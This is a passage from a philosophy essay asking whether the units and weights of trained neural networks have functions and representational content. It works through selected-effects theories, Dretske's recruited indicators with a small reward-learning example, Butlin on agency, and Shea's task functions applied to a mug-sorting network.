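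Pruning a network means deleting some of its connections. In experiments first reported in 2018, Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin trained small image classifiers, deleted the connections with the smallest weights, reset the remaining weights to their original random values, and trained what was left. They found subnetworks with less than a fifth of the original connections that learned as well as the full network. The same subnetworks usually did worse when they started from new random values. Frankle and Carbin compared these subnetworks, which the full network contained by luck from the start, to winning lottery tickets.

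Vivek Ramanujan and colleagues went further in 2019. They took a large network with random weights and, without training the weights, chose which connections to keep. One of the resulting subnetworks matched an ordinary trained network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

Here some connections stay and others go because of their effects, but nothing makes copies of itself, so the process fits Garson's theory but not Hull's definition. This is one of the better examples of selection inside a network, and gradient descent did the selecting. Ramanujan's team gave each connection a score, adjusted the scores by gradient descent, and used them to decide which connections to keep.

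These results encouraged the idea that ordinary training also works by selecting lucky parts of a random network. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) describes training roughly this way, with gradient descent as a selective force acting on variation in the starting weights. The clock-arithmetic networks fit this description quite well, and Ding and colleagues compare their surviving circles to winning tickets. But later pruning experiments gave the idea less support. Frankle and other colleagues found that in larger networks the method worked only if they reset the weights to their values from slightly after the start of training, so the early steps had added something the random start lacked. Zhuang Liu and colleagues found that with a well-chosen learning rate, the original random values were no better than new ones.

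Engineers also choose between whole networks. They may train several from different random starts and keep the one that does best on new data. The networks do compete, but only once, so Kingsbury would presumably class this as sorting. The problem of the grass weight also returns on a much larger scale, because everything in the winning network stays, whether or not it helped. Choosing this way could at most give a function to the network as a whole, and would do little to give one to the dog unit.

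Reinforcement learning resembles the pigeon's training because rewarded actions become more frequent. The process repeats, so it may be a better case of selection by Kingsbury's standard than choosing between finished networks. However, the actions vary and multiply, not the weights that produce them.

Plain gradient descent, as used to train an ordinary classifier, is the least clear case because it never tries out two networks, or two versions of the dog unit, and keeps the better one.

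*Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution* (2022) instead compares the weights to a body and training to the way a body adapts during its life. A muscle, for example, grows with use without competing against other possible muscles. On this view, a trained weight might have a derived function, as a new bee dance does, but only if the training procedure had a function of its own.

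### Whether functions need a population

The critic may be focusing on the wrong feature of natural selection. If a trained weight is there because of its effect on the loss, just as hearts are there because they pumped blood, it may not matter whether the weight ever competed with alternatives.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) call the training of a language model "a form of artificial selection" and say that the function of a particular configuration of weights depends on its role in lowering the loss. They accept that mutations are random whereas training moves the weights towards lower loss, but they think this difference is irrelevant. They argue that optimisation in both cases gives a clear sense of a goal and of the difference between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

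They seem right about randomness. If mutations that improved the heart had been somewhat more common than chance, hearts would still be for pumping. But the lack of rivals is a bigger difference, and they don't address it. They say that configurations that reduce error are more likely to last, yet hardly any configuration lasts in gradient descent. Each update replaces the previous configuration, and a good one early in training is as sure to be replaced as a bad one.

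Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, offers a theory of selection that needs neither a population nor reproduction. It starts from an example that Richard Dawkins and Karen Neander used in different forms, in which a lock has 23 wheels of letters and one correct phrase. Spinning all the wheels once a second and starting afresh each time would take about 10²⁵ years to find the phrase, but leaving each wheel alone once it showed the right letter would cut that to about ten minutes. There is only one lock and it has no offspring, yet it reaches a phrase that chance alone would almost never produce.

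Arthur gives three conditions for this kind of process: a system's features vary randomly over time, some of its states last longer than others, and each state is about as likely to last as the states just before it. A completely random search fails the last condition because it keeps nothing from one attempt to the next. Rocks on a beach fail the first because the waves only filter existing rocks, and no new variation arises.

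Arthur counts stochastic gradient descent as cumulative selection. The weights keep changing, and they change faster when the loss is high because the gradients are larger, so low-loss states last longer. A small learning rate keeps each state close to the one before. Arthur admits that the changes aren't purely random, but argues that allowing a biased search does little harm, since the breeding of domestic animals is also directed.

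The comparison with breeding is imperfect because a breeder picks from animals that already differ, whereas gradient descent calculates which change would help and makes it. We could also remove the randomness from training by using all the data at every step, and a small network would still learn. Training would then fail Arthur's first condition, although the part that improves the weights would be the same. It would be odd if the dog unit's function depended on whether the engineers had used random samples of the data. But Arthur includes neural networks mostly "to stimulate ideas" and doesn't discuss whether they have functions.

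Timing is also a problem, because only past effects can give an item a selected-effect function. When the dog weight first goes from 0 to 0.1, a dog weight of 0.1 has never helped the model. The rule raises the weight because a higher weight *would* help, which sounds more like planning than selection.

Later in training, the explanation looks more like the one we give for hearts. Once the dog weight is near 1, it stays there because the outputs it helps to produce are nearly correct. If it drifted to 0.8, the model would make errors on dogs, and those errors would push it back. The weight's actual effects now explain why it has that value. Selection similarly keeps a useful trait in place by removing harmful mutations as they arise. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions Schwartz's proposal that, during periods when no such mutations occur, a trait keeps its function as long as it remains useful.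 This is another reason to base trained functions on the later part of training, when a weight's own effects keep it in place.

This version of the reply correctly excludes the weight on the input that is always 0, which lasts without doing anything. Arthur's idea of lasting longer doesn't exclude that weight so easily, and it also covers some strange cases. Arthur discusses an imaginary planet where black daisies absorb sunlight and warm their surroundings until the heat limits their growth. The planet's reflectiveness then settles at a lasting level, although the planet is hotter than is best for the daisies. That counts as cumulative selection, but we would hardly say that the reflectiveness was *for* anything.

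But a thing can also be there because of its effects without having a function. Larry Wright proposed a definition in 1973 that came close to treating the two as the same, and Christopher Boorse soon found a counterexample. A hose in a laboratory springs a leak, and the gas knocks out the scientist who comes to repair it. The leak continues because it knocked him out, but knocking him out isn't its function. One could answer that a function needs a long series of adjustments, and this happened only once.

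A river delta is harder to exclude. Its channels compete for water, and the ones that carry more stay open while the others fill with silt. The channels vary, they affect one another's chances of staying open, and again and again some outlast others because of what they do. They seem to meet Garson's conditions as well as the condition about effects, yet most people wouldn't say a channel is for carrying water in the way a vein is for carrying blood.

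This makes the demand for a population seem less important, because the delta has a population and we still hesitate to give its channels functions. Shea avoids the dispute by treating learning from feedback as a way of stabilising behaviour in its own right, an approach that *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) considers for language models. Defenders of the selected-effects view need some other way to distinguish the vein from the channel. The usual answer in biology is that the vein helped animals survive and reproduce, whereas the dog unit helped lower a loss that mattered only because people had chosen it.

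## Dretske's recruited indicators and agents trained by reward

Dretske's theory avoids the dispute about populations because the history it requires is one individual's learning. In his 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*, a state comes to represent something when learning gives it control over a movement because of what it indicates. A simple program that learns from reward seems to meet this condition, but it is harder to say whether a large network does.

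### How an indicator gains a function

Dretske wanted to explain how beliefs could affect what we do. Suppose Fred walks to the kitchen because he thinks there is beer in the fridge. Neuroscience should one day be able to trace each of his muscle movements back to electrical signals, and that explanation won't mention what any of the signals are about. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, set out Dretske's answer, which separates two questions about the same behaviour.

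In their example, a friend's garage door opens as the day gets warmer because the heat bends a metal strip in a thermostat, which closes a circuit and starts the motor. Dretske calls the rise in temperature the triggering cause. The structuring cause is whatever arranged the system so that this trigger has this effect. It explains why anyone connected a thermostat to the garage door. Perhaps the friend wanted to cool the house, or did it as a joke. Dretske's own example, in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, is a computer. Moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, while the hardware and programming are the structuring causes.

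For Dretske, a piece of behaviour is a process in which an internal state, C, causes a movement, M. Beliefs help to explain why C causes M and not some other movement, so they belong to the structuring explanation. His main example is a rat that gets food for pressing a lever, but only while a light is on:

1. Before training, some state C in the rat reliably goes with the light being on, which we can call F. C indicates F but has no effect on the lever.
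2. The rat happens to press the lever while the light is on, and food follows.
3. After more successes, C comes to cause pressing. This happens because C indicates F. If a different state had gone with the light, training would have connected that state to the lever instead.
4. C thereby gains the function of indicating F, and so represents that the light is on.

Dretske regards the state recruited in step 3 as a simple belief because the rat now uses it to steer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers call his theory "teleoinformational" because it combines functions with the information that indicators carry.

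The strip in a thermostat also has the function of indicating temperature, but an engineer connected it to the furnace knowing that it does so. Its function therefore depends on the engineer's beliefs, much as the meaning of the label "dog detector" did. In the rat, the correlation between C and the light explains the connection, and the rat doesn't need a belief about that correlation. Lockery and Stich add that even a complete description of a rat's neurons wouldn't explain why it presses the lever when the light goes on and its identical twin doesn't, since explaining that requires knowing what happened to each rat.

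Daniel Dennett asked in 1991 why the connection has to come from learning and not from evolution or design. One reply is that plants would otherwise count as agents. The scarlet gilia changes the colour of its flowers in midsummer, so it must have a state that correlates with the season and causes the change, yet it would be odd to say that thought governs its flowering. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, finds this reply unsatisfying by itself and suggests adding that an agent needs some independence from the information that went into its initial design. Millikan and Papineau don't require individual learning for representation, as their accounts of the frog show.

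### A light detector that learns

Imagine an agent with a detector whose output, x, is 1 when a light is on and 0 when it is off. In training, the light is on only when there is food ahead. On each trial the agent either moves forward or stays put, and the probability that it moves forward is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θx))

This is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The weight θ (theta) connects the detector to the movement. At the start θ is 0, so p is 0.5 whether or not the light is on. The detector already indicates food, but it does not influence what the agent does.

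If the agent moves forward, a standard rule for learning from reward changes the weight as follows:

θ ← θ + η × reward × (1 − p) × x

With a learning rate η of 0.5 and a reward of 1, the first approach to the light raises θ by 0.5 × 1 × 0.5, which is 0.25. The second raises it by 0.5 × 1 × 0.44, or about 0.22.

| Stage | θ | Chance of moving forward, light on | Chance of moving forward, light off |
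|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After one rewarded approach | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| After two rewarded approaches | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.50 |

Recruitment happens when θ first rises from 0 to 0.25, because that change gives the detector some control over the movement. The second change strengthens the connection. Moving forward and finding the food both help to cause the recruitment, but neither is the recruitment itself.

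But recruitment also has to happen *because of* what the detector indicates, and a single step can't show that. Suppose the detector responded to a hum unrelated to food, food was ahead half the time, and a wasted trip brought a reward of −1. The agent might find food on its first trip by luck, and θ would rise to 0.25 as before. Over many trials, though, the gains and losses would tend to cancel, so θ would have no steady trend. The light detector, by contrast, would keep gaining influence. So the correlation with food explains the trend of the training better than it explains the first step. Lockery and Stich describe recruitment as gradual, which fits the example better than Dretske's claim that C gains its meaning "at the very moment" when what it indicates becomes relevant.

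Suppose that, after training, someone turns on the light when there is no food. During training, the detector indicated both the light and the food. It is now wrong if it represents food, but right if it represents the light. Food seems the better candidate, because θ would not have risen if moving towards the light had never led to food.

Lockery and Stich object to this way of choosing. They use Dretske's example of a bird that eats foul-tasting monarch butterflies and learns to avoid them. It then also avoids viceroys, a harmless species that looks the same, and any monarchs that lack the poison. The bird learned only from the foul-tasting monarchs, so on Dretske's account its state should represent only those. By the same reasoning, if a rat gets food for only some of its presses in the light, its state represents only the flashes that led to food. Lockery and Stich find this implausible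 because the rat learns about the light in general and keeps pressing when no food comes. But if the state instead represents everything that sets it off, the disjunction problem returns.

Dretske's definition of indication makes the difficulty worse. According to *Dretske on Explaining Behavior* (Ludwig, 1993), he holds that a state indicates a condition only if, given fixed background conditions, the condition is certain to hold when the state occurs. If food accompanied only 80% of the lights, our detector wouldn't indicate food, but training would still raise θ. The light would then be the only candidate for the detector's content. A small change in the food supply would switch that content from food to light, even though the agent behaved much the same. A looser definition avoids the switch, but we again have to choose between food and light.

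Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, concludes that Dretske's attempt to explain representation by combining correlation with function fails, but in a way that suggests how to build a better theory. Slater, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, argues that adding learning doesn't ensure that misrepresentation is possible. The light agent suggests a partial answer, since its surroundings could change after training and lead it to misrepresent them. But this answer works only if the training environment sets the standard for correct representation, in which case the history of success matters more than strict indication.

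Ludwig also objects that content can't explain behaviour in the way Dretske wants. C gains its function by coming to cause M, so its having that function can't explain why it came to cause M. In the example, θ first rose because the light went with food, and at that point the detector had no function. One could reply that mentioning the content points us to the earlier correlation, but Ludwig asks why we wouldn't just mention the correlation. This is a serious problem for Dretske's account of how beliefs explain behaviour, but much less of one for the claim that the trained detector has a content, because a content can result from training without having caused any of it.

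### Classifiers, game players and instrumental value

Dretske also used recruitment to define agency. Roughly, a system acts when a state produces an output that the system learned to produce because of what the state correlates with. Butlin points out that image classifiers such as AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, meet this condition. During training, some pattern of activations comes to correlate with pictures of pandas, and training preserves the weights that lead from this pattern to the label "panda". Butlin thinks calling AlexNet an agent is a mistake, because it performs a function, as a heart does, but pursues no goal.

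His objection is to Dretske's account of agency and doesn't show that the panda pattern fails to represent pandas. The dog unit could therefore have content even if its classifier isn't an agent.

According to Butlin, AlexNet's training isn't sensitive to instrumental value, meaning the value an output has because of what it makes possible later. He contrasts it with DQN, a system that learned to play Atari games in 2015. DQN receives the picture on the screen and the game score, and it estimates how much reward will eventually follow from each action. The estimate for taking action a in state s is Q(s, a). After each action, DQN adjusts this estimate in the direction of the temporal difference error:

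R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward the system has just received, and Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best action in the new state. The discount factor γ (gamma) makes later rewards count for less.

For example, suppose the light agent has a switch. Pressing it turns on the light and releases food but earns no reward, and moving forward then earns 1 and ends the round. Both estimates start at 0, the learning rate is 0.5, and γ is 0.9. In the first round, the estimate for pressing stays at 0 and the estimate for moving forward rises to 0.5. In the second round, pressing leads to an action with an estimate of 0.5, so the error is 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45, and the estimate for pressing rises to about 0.23 even though pressing itself earns no reward.

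AlexNet couldn't learn anything like this, because its label for one picture has no effect on which picture comes next, and its loss compares each output only with the right answer for that picture. On Butlin's instrumental view, a system is an agent if and only if it produces some outputs selectively through a process that includes learning and is sensitive to instrumental value. The process must use information about how outputs affect later inputs and have the function of promoting some form of feedback over whole episodes.

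By this standard, the original light agent doesn't count as an agent, even though training recruited its detector. Each trial was separate, so moving forward had no effect on whether the light came on next. Butlin says much the same about bandit problems, in which a system learns which of several options gives the most reward while its surroundings don't change.

The instrumental view also excludes some systems that behave exactly like agents. Suppose we record what the switch-pressing agent does and train a second network to copy it by supervised learning. The value of pressing the switch explains the recorded behavior, but the copy's learning process was never sensitive to that value, since it was trained only to match the record. Butlin therefore says the copy isn't an agent. He says the same of language models with only pretraining, whose predictions don't affect the text they see next.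 Models that also go through reinforcement learning in post-training are a separate case.

Anyone who judges agency by present abilities will reject the verdict on the copy. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026), for example, takes the essential property of agency to be the ability to model the outcomes of one's actions counterfactually. This seems to exclude DQN as well, since DQN estimates how good an action is without predicting its outcome.

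Other reinforcement learners do make such predictions. Butlin describes one, R-Max, that keeps a table of the state it predicts after each action and another of the reward it predicts in each state. It looks a fixed number of steps ahead and chooses the action that begins the most rewarding sequence. In a later paper, *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), Butlin argues that systems that search ahead this way are capable of something we may reasonably call action for reasons. Reinforcement learners without such models can still be minimal agents.

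Forward search may also help with another of Ludwig's objections to Dretske. The belief that someone has insulted you might lead you to shout, plot revenge or do nothing, depending on what else you believe and want. If the belief got its content by being recruited for one movement, that content wouldn't explain the others. Ludwig doubts that reinforcement could recruit a state for a role this flexible. But an entry in R-Max's table recording that the switch turns on the light would favour pressing if the light led to food, and count against it if the light led to a shock. It is natural to say that the entry is about what the switch does, although training never tied it to a particular movement. DQN's estimates seem to be about how much reward will follow. Neither fits Dretske's pattern of one indicator and one movement, so a theory of their contents has to consider how the system uses them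 to choose actions.

### Built indicators, chosen rewards and frozen weights

Dretske's rat could detect the light before its training began, but a network with random weights usually contains nothing that reliably indicates dogs. The same training builds the dog unit and connects it to the label, so it seems that training couldn't have recruited the unit for what it already indicated.

Lockery and Stich discuss a related worry about real nervous systems. The sea slug *Aplysia* withdraws its gill when something touches a fleshy spout called the siphon. It has more than 20 sensory neurons that respond to touches in different places on the siphon. When experimenters pair one neuron's activity with a shock to the tail, that neuron's connection to the gill muscles becomes stronger, while an unpaired neuron's connection doesn't. Since all the connections existed beforehand, Lockery and Stich conclude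 that recruitment doesn't require a new connection, as long as what the neuron indicates explains why its connection was the one that changed. But in this case the neurons already indicated touches before any learning took place.

A slightly larger version of the light agent shows that training can work without ready-made indicators. Suppose two units stand between the detector and the movement. By chance, the first has an activity of 0.3 in the light and 0.1 in the dark, while the second has an activity of 0.2 in both. The weights leading from them to the movement start at 0, and each changes in proportion to its unit's activity. After one rewarded move in the light and one wasted move in the dark, which earns a reward of −1, the first unit's weight is about 0.05 and the second's is almost exactly 0. The first unit was a poor indicator, but training used it because it was more active in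 the light than in the dark. Once that unit influences the movement, training also starts to change the weights leading into it, which makes it respond more strongly to the light.

Dretske's order of events therefore holds for many of the small steps, though not for training as a whole. The unit indicated hardly anything at the beginning, so its content has to depend on what it indicated later, as training improved it and kept it in use. *Inducing Functions through Reinforcement Learning without Task Specification* (2021) proposes using reward to produce high-level functions inside a network without specifying them as tasks, and any indicators that arose this way would be of the built kind. Engineers can also create a case much closer to the rat by taking a network that already recognises objects, keeping its weights fixed, and using reward to train only a new final layer that chooses actions.

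Another difficulty is that if an engineer's purposes explain the thermostat, they may also explain an agent whose reward an engineer chose. Dretske wrote in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible, because intelligence has to come from learning and being artificial rules that out. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* mentions learning in artificial neural networks.

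An engineer can reward an agent for finding food without knowing anything about the light, whereas an engineer setting θ to 0.47 by hand would need some reason to connect the light to the movement, such as knowing that the light goes with food. When the engineer only chooses the reward, the relation between light and food explains why the detector gained its influence, as it does with the rat. Dretske treats the rat as his central case even though an experimenter chose which of its presses would bring food.

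The rat and the agent still differ, because the experimenter didn't make food matter to the rat. Dretske identifies a basic desire for a result with a tendency to strengthen whatever connections lead to it, and engineers wrote that tendency into the agent's program. We therefore have more reason to question whether the agent *wants* food than whether its detector indicates food.

Engineers often stop training a system once it performs well enough, and its weights then stay fixed. If being an agent means being able to learn, the system stops being one when training ends. Butlin prefers to count an output as an action if the right kind of learning helped produce it. On his view, a system becomes an agent gradually, as learning explains more of what it does, and it remains one after its weights are frozen. The same reasoning applies to functions. If we freeze θ at 0.47, the light still makes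 the agent more likely to move forward, and it does so because of past rewards.

Freezing also makes it clearer when the detector is wrong. Suppose that from now on the light comes on only when there is no food. A frozen agent will keep moving towards it 62% of the time, and if its detector had the function of indicating food, the detector will misrepresent each time the light comes on. If the agent were still learning and got a reward of −1 for a wasted trip, its chance of moving forward in the light would fall to 57% after one mistake, and eventually its detector might gain the function of indicating that there is no food. During the change, it would be hard to say which part of the agent's history set the standard for correctness.

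## Task functions as a broader basis for content

The theories discussed so far require the dog unit to have its own function, acquired through selection or recruitment. Shea starts instead with what the whole system achieves, such as labelling pictures correctly. If training gave the network that task, the unit's activity can get its content from how it contributes to it. This account doesn't require a population of rival units or an indicator that existed before training.

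### What makes an outcome a task function

Shea's definition has two parts. An outcome F is a task function of a system S if

1. S produces F robustly, meaning in response to a range of different inputs and in a range of different relevant external conditions; and
2. either producing F in the past helped to stabilise it, through natural selection, through learning from feedback or by keeping an organism alive, or someone deliberately designed S to produce F.

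A squirrel raiding a bird feeder shows what robustness involves. It gets the nuts despite the wind, the thin branch and the collar meant to keep squirrels off, and if it falls it starts again from the ground. Shea doesn't require the system to have several methods. A plant that scatters its seeds in every direction can robustly get one into a patch of light, if several cues about the season affect when it scatters them. A ball that shakes all the time will also reach the bottom of a shallow crater from many starting points, but it doesn't qualify, because nothing that happens to it affects its shaking.

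The inputs have to differ in kind. A device that reacts at 20°C will probably react at 19.5°C too, and the two temperatures count as one input. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes. This plant doesn't meet the condition, but it would barely meet it if a change in light also made the flowers close.

The stabilising processes all make an outcome more likely because of what it led to before. A child who claps and sees her parent smile will clap more, so making the parent smile becomes a function of her clapping, whether or not evolution played a part. The bacterium *E. coli* swims in a straight line until it detects a rising level of a harmful chemical, then tumbles and sets off in a random direction. This has helped keep that bacterium alive, so getting away from the chemical is a function of its behaviour even if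 we ignore its ancestors. The processes can also conflict, as when a rat learns to press a lever to stimulate the reward centres in its brain and so acquires a task function that does not help it survive or reproduce.

### Why Shea requires both parts

Shea imagines a simple machine that moves along a line and stops at a point T, wherever it starts. If a fault makes it go just as robustly to a different point, robustness alone can't determine whether the machine has failed or now has a new goal. But if the machine has been recharging at T, its past visits there help explain why it is still running, so stopping elsewhere is a failure. Because a system formed by chance has no such history, Shea accepts that it would represent nothing at first.

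Likely future benefits couldn't replace this history as the basis for functions. Almost any outcome would be useful in some circumstances, so a system would have far too many functions. A benefit that hasn't happened yet also can't explain why the system produces the outcome now.

A rifle's firing pin shows why history or design isn't enough without robustness. Someone designed the pin to set off the cartridge, but every pull of the trigger moves it the same way and causes the same explosion. A mechanical description covers every case, and saying that the pin represents something would add nothing. The machine on the line, by contrast, reaches T from many places and with many different patterns of wheel movement. To see what these cases have in common, we have to mention where the charger is.

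In a 2022 reply to critics, Shea presents this as a hypothesis about explanation in cognitive science. Only some of a system's outputs are successes that correct representation could explain, and he thinks these are its task functions in many central cases. He also thinks the two parts go together in nature because animals that can get food in varied conditions tend to survive, and learning makes them better at getting it.

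### Correlations and maps

A system needs some way to fit its behaviour to its surroundings, and Shea describes two relations it can use. One is correlational information. A state carries information about a condition G if the probability of G given the state, P(G | state), differs from P(G). A system can exploit this correlation only if the correlation holds for a single underlying reason. Suppose someone gets ill after eating meat of a particular shade of green and then avoids leaves of that shade. If the leaves happen to contain a plant toxin, avoiding them is wise, but only by accident, because bacteria made the meat green. By contrast, someone who has learned from a few young trees that the number of rings matches a tree's age in years can rely on the rule for a tree with 42 rings, because the same process produced its rings.

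On Shea's account, a state represents a condition if its correlation with that condition directly helps to explain how the system performs its task. Most of a state's correlations are not part of its content. The frog's signal correlates with small dark things, but to explain how frogs fed using this correlation, we must add that such things were often food. The signal's correlation with nutritious flying objects explains the feeding without that addition, so nutritious flying objects are the better candidate for the signal's content.

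The system must also use the correlation. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) separates the questions of whether a state carries information, whether the information is relevant to the system's goals, whether it is in a usable format and whether the system uses it. A researcher might train a simple decoder to read a dog's breed from a layer of our classifier, even though the later layers ignore the breed. On Shea's account, the layer then doesn't represent breed, because breed doesn't help to explain how the network gets its labels right.

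The other relation is structural correspondence, which is what makes a map useful. Each internal state v stands for a thing f(v), and some relation V holds between two states exactly when a relation H holds between the corresponding things:

V(v₁, v₂) ↔ H(f(v₁), f(v₂))

This condition is easy to satisfy if V can be any relation we like. The pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London correspond in this sense to the towns of India if we pair them up arbitrarily and call two pebbles "close" whenever their towns are close. Shea contrasts the pebbles with the maps of the Survey of India, on which visible distances matched distances that mattered to the colonial government. He therefore requires that the system respond systematically to V in its processing, and that H matter to its task.

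Rats seem to meet both requirements. Their brains contain place cells, which each fire when the rat is in a particular place, and cells for neighbouring places tend to activate one another. Before a rat sets off for food, its place cells often fire in the order of the route it is about to take. If the rat compares possible routes this way and picks the one with the shortest sequence, the correspondence between co-activation and nearness helps to explain how it reaches the food efficiently. In that case, the co-activation of two cells represents that their places are near each other.

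Vervet monkeys have separate alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. We could order the calls by how high off the ground each predator lives, but the monkeys respond to each call separately and never use that ordering, so the ordering represents nothing.

### A network that sorts mugs

Shea applies his account to ALCOVE, a 1992 network that learns to categorise objects by first identifying each individual object. A smaller network can work the same way.

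Suppose an office robot puts away four mugs. Anna owns a large dark one and a small pale one, while Ben owns a large pale one and a small dark one. The network receives a size reading x₁, which is 1 for large and 0 for small, and a shade reading x₂, which is 1 for dark and 0 for pale. It computes two middle values and adds them:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

h₂ = max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂)

output = h₁ + h₂

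The first value is 1 for a large dark mug and 0 for the others, and the second is 1 only for a small pale mug. The arm puts a mug on Anna's shelf if the output is above 0.5, and on Ben's otherwise. Suppose gradient descent produced these weights during practice with the real mugs, and someone indicated the right shelf after each attempt.

The robot's task is to put each mug on its owner's shelf. The outcome is fairly robust, since different readings can lead to the same shelf, the robot can find a mug anywhere on the table, and the arm corrects its path if someone knocks it. Learning from feedback stabilised this outcome, because putting mugs on the wrong shelf produced errors that changed the weights until the mugs went to the right places.

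To find the content of h₁, suppose the kitchen light gets worse after training, so the shade reading is wrong one time in ten. If the robot meets the four mugs equally often, h₁ carries information about at least four conditions.

| Condition | Chance overall | Chance when h₁ is active |
|---|---|---|
| The readings are "large" and "dark" | 25% | 100% |
| The mug is Anna's large dark one | 25% | 90% |
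| The mug belongs to Anna | 50% | 90% |
| The mug will go on Anna's shelf | 50% | 100% |

As with the dog unit and its pixels, the perfect correlations are poor candidates for content. The correlation with the readings explains success only if we add that the readings usually fit the mug. The correlation with the shelf is perfect whether or not the shelf is the right one, so it doesn't explain success by itself.

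Shea suggests testing a candidate by asking how performance would change if the correlation became stronger or weaker. If better lighting reduced the wrong readings to one in twenty, h₁ would coincide with Anna's large dark mug 95% of the time, and the robot would put 95% of the mugs away correctly instead of 90%. But the correlation with Anna's ownership would improve by the same amount, so this test can't distinguish between the mug and its owner.

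Shea breaks the same tie in ALCOVE by considering the whole process. The readings carry information about size and shade, and the output carries information about the owner. If h₁ represented only that the mug is Anna's, we would miss the step in which the network recognises individual mugs, and we couldn't explain why the network has two middle values. So the content of h₁ is that Anna's large dark mug is there. If Ben's large pale mug looks dark in the bad light, h₁ misrepresents it, which explains why the mug ends up on Anna's shelf.

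However, "a large dark mug is there" would do almost as well. The two contents differ in accuracy only when a visitor brings in a large dark mug, which the robot will put on Anna's shelf. In that case h₁ is already wrong if it is about Anna's mug, but if it is about any large dark mug, the mistake comes only at the output. In ALCOVE, Shea prefers the individual object to its features because he thinks this better explains how the network does its job. It is hard to be as confident about which explanation is better for the mugs, and the content of h₁ depends on the answer. Shea replies that every science relies on objective facts about what explains what, and he accepts that some contents are indeterminate.

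### What changes for gradient descent

Shea counts learning as a stabilising process in its own right, so it matters much less that gradient descent does not select among rivals. He also says that an outcome can become stable because the system came close to it, or because doing something else had bad consequences. This fits gradient descent well, since a network improves mainly by correcting its errors. The mug robot could get its task function from near misses, even if it put few mugs away correctly in early training.

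Shea also notes that his account, unlike Dretske's, allows a correlation to develop while the system is learning to use it, and gives the training of artificial neural networks as an example. On his account, the dog unit does not need a single identifiable consumer, because its content depends on how all the parts together perform the task. This makes the account easier to apply to networks in which values skip layers or feed back into earlier ones.

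A critic can still ask whether gradient descent is learning in the relevant sense. Shea doesn't define learning from feedback, but points to the category that behavioural scientists use. His discussion of ALCOVE shows that he includes trained networks. This seems reasonable, because errors change what the network does and correct performance then persists. It is easier to show that a network learns from feedback than that it contains a population of competing circuits.

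However, it matters which outcome the training stabilised. If the mug network had learned only from labelled photographs, it would never have put a mug on a shelf during training, so training would have stabilised correct labelling. Putting mugs on the right shelves would still be a task function, but only because someone designed the robot to do it.

### Difficulties with the definition

Shea lists particular stabilising processes because a more general definition would let in cases like the leaking hose. The list also excludes the channels of a river delta. It looks rather ad hoc, as if chosen to fit the cases we wanted. Shea's defence is that selection, learning and survival are the processes that accompany robust behaviour and useful internal states, so we learn a lot about a system from knowing that one of them has occurred.

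There is a good reason to include learning, but the clause about survival is less secure. Shea restricts it to organisms and takes the notion of an organism from biology without defining it. Yet his machine on the line, which isn't an organism, gets a task function by recharging its batteries. If we keep the restriction, the machine needs some other basis for its function, such as learning where the charger is. If we drop it, we need a new reason to exclude the hose. Trained networks can avoid this problem because they can qualify under the clause about learning.

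The clause about design raises the old worry that an engineer could give a unit content by writing "dog detector" beside it. Shea includes design because people can build things that no feedback would stabilise, such as a robot that finds a power source and uses the energy to blow itself up. He admits that a function from design depends on the designer's thoughts, so it can't explain where content originally comes from. But an engineer can set the robot's task without knowing that h₁ exists, just as one can reward the light agent without knowing about the light. The content of h₁ still depends on how it helps with that task.

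Shea accepts that robustness comes in degrees, and he thinks that talk of representation explains more when the outcome is more robust. So there is no sharp line between systems that represent and systems that don't. This seems fine for animals and large networks, but it has an odd result for the light agent that learned to move towards food. Its detector responds only to the light, so reaching the food isn't a robust outcome and Shea's account gives the detector no content. If we added a second detector for a sound that also went with food, the agent would barely qualify, like the plant that responds to both temperature and light. It is hard to believe that adding the second detector would make the first one represent something. Shea could answer that he offers only sufficient conditions for content, and that simple agents may have content on some other basis.

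### Comparing the insides of different models

Landau and Keren recommended an account of this kind to machine-learning researchers in July 2026, in response to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Huh and colleagues had proposed in 2024 that as models get larger and better, their internal states become more alike because they all approximate the same underlying reality. To test for this likeness, they checked whether inputs that produce similar activations in one model also do so in another. They found that this agreement increased with the models' size and ability, even between models that handle different kinds of data.

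Landau and Keren object that we can't tell from this agreement what any of the activations represent. Two models may arrange their activations in the same way, but under Shea's conditions on structural correspondence, the arrangement represents nothing unless a model's processing responds to it and it helps the model with some task. Some of the agreement may also be due to chance. Landau and Keren cite work by Gröger and colleagues, who showed in 2026 that larger models offer more opportunities for accidental matches. When Gröger's team corrected for this, many of the reported effects disappeared, although some agreement remained at a more local level.

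Landau and Keren suggest asking what activations contribute to particular tasks, rather than comparing activations in general, and using interpretability research to find out which parts of a model make those contributions. This is good advice, but they don't try it on a network or discuss robustness. They also describe Shea as emphasising the downstream consumers of representations. Shea does think downstream use matters, but he denies that content depends on a special consumer, so researchers following him would have to explain how all the relevant parts perform the task together.

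A large model may also use the same activations for several tasks. Shea allows a single state to have different contents for different uses. For example, one signal in a worm's nervous system is both an instruction to its muscles to push forward and a report to a balancing reflex that the worm is about to move. Two models with matching activation patterns could therefore represent different things if training had given them different tasks.

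## Swampman, random weights and copied weights

If training determines what a network's states represent, then two networks with identical weights could represent different things, and one of them might represent nothing. Philosophers first argued about this consequence for humans. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stood nearby. The lightning breaks his body down into its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into a physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, moves into Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy articles, and no one can tell the difference.

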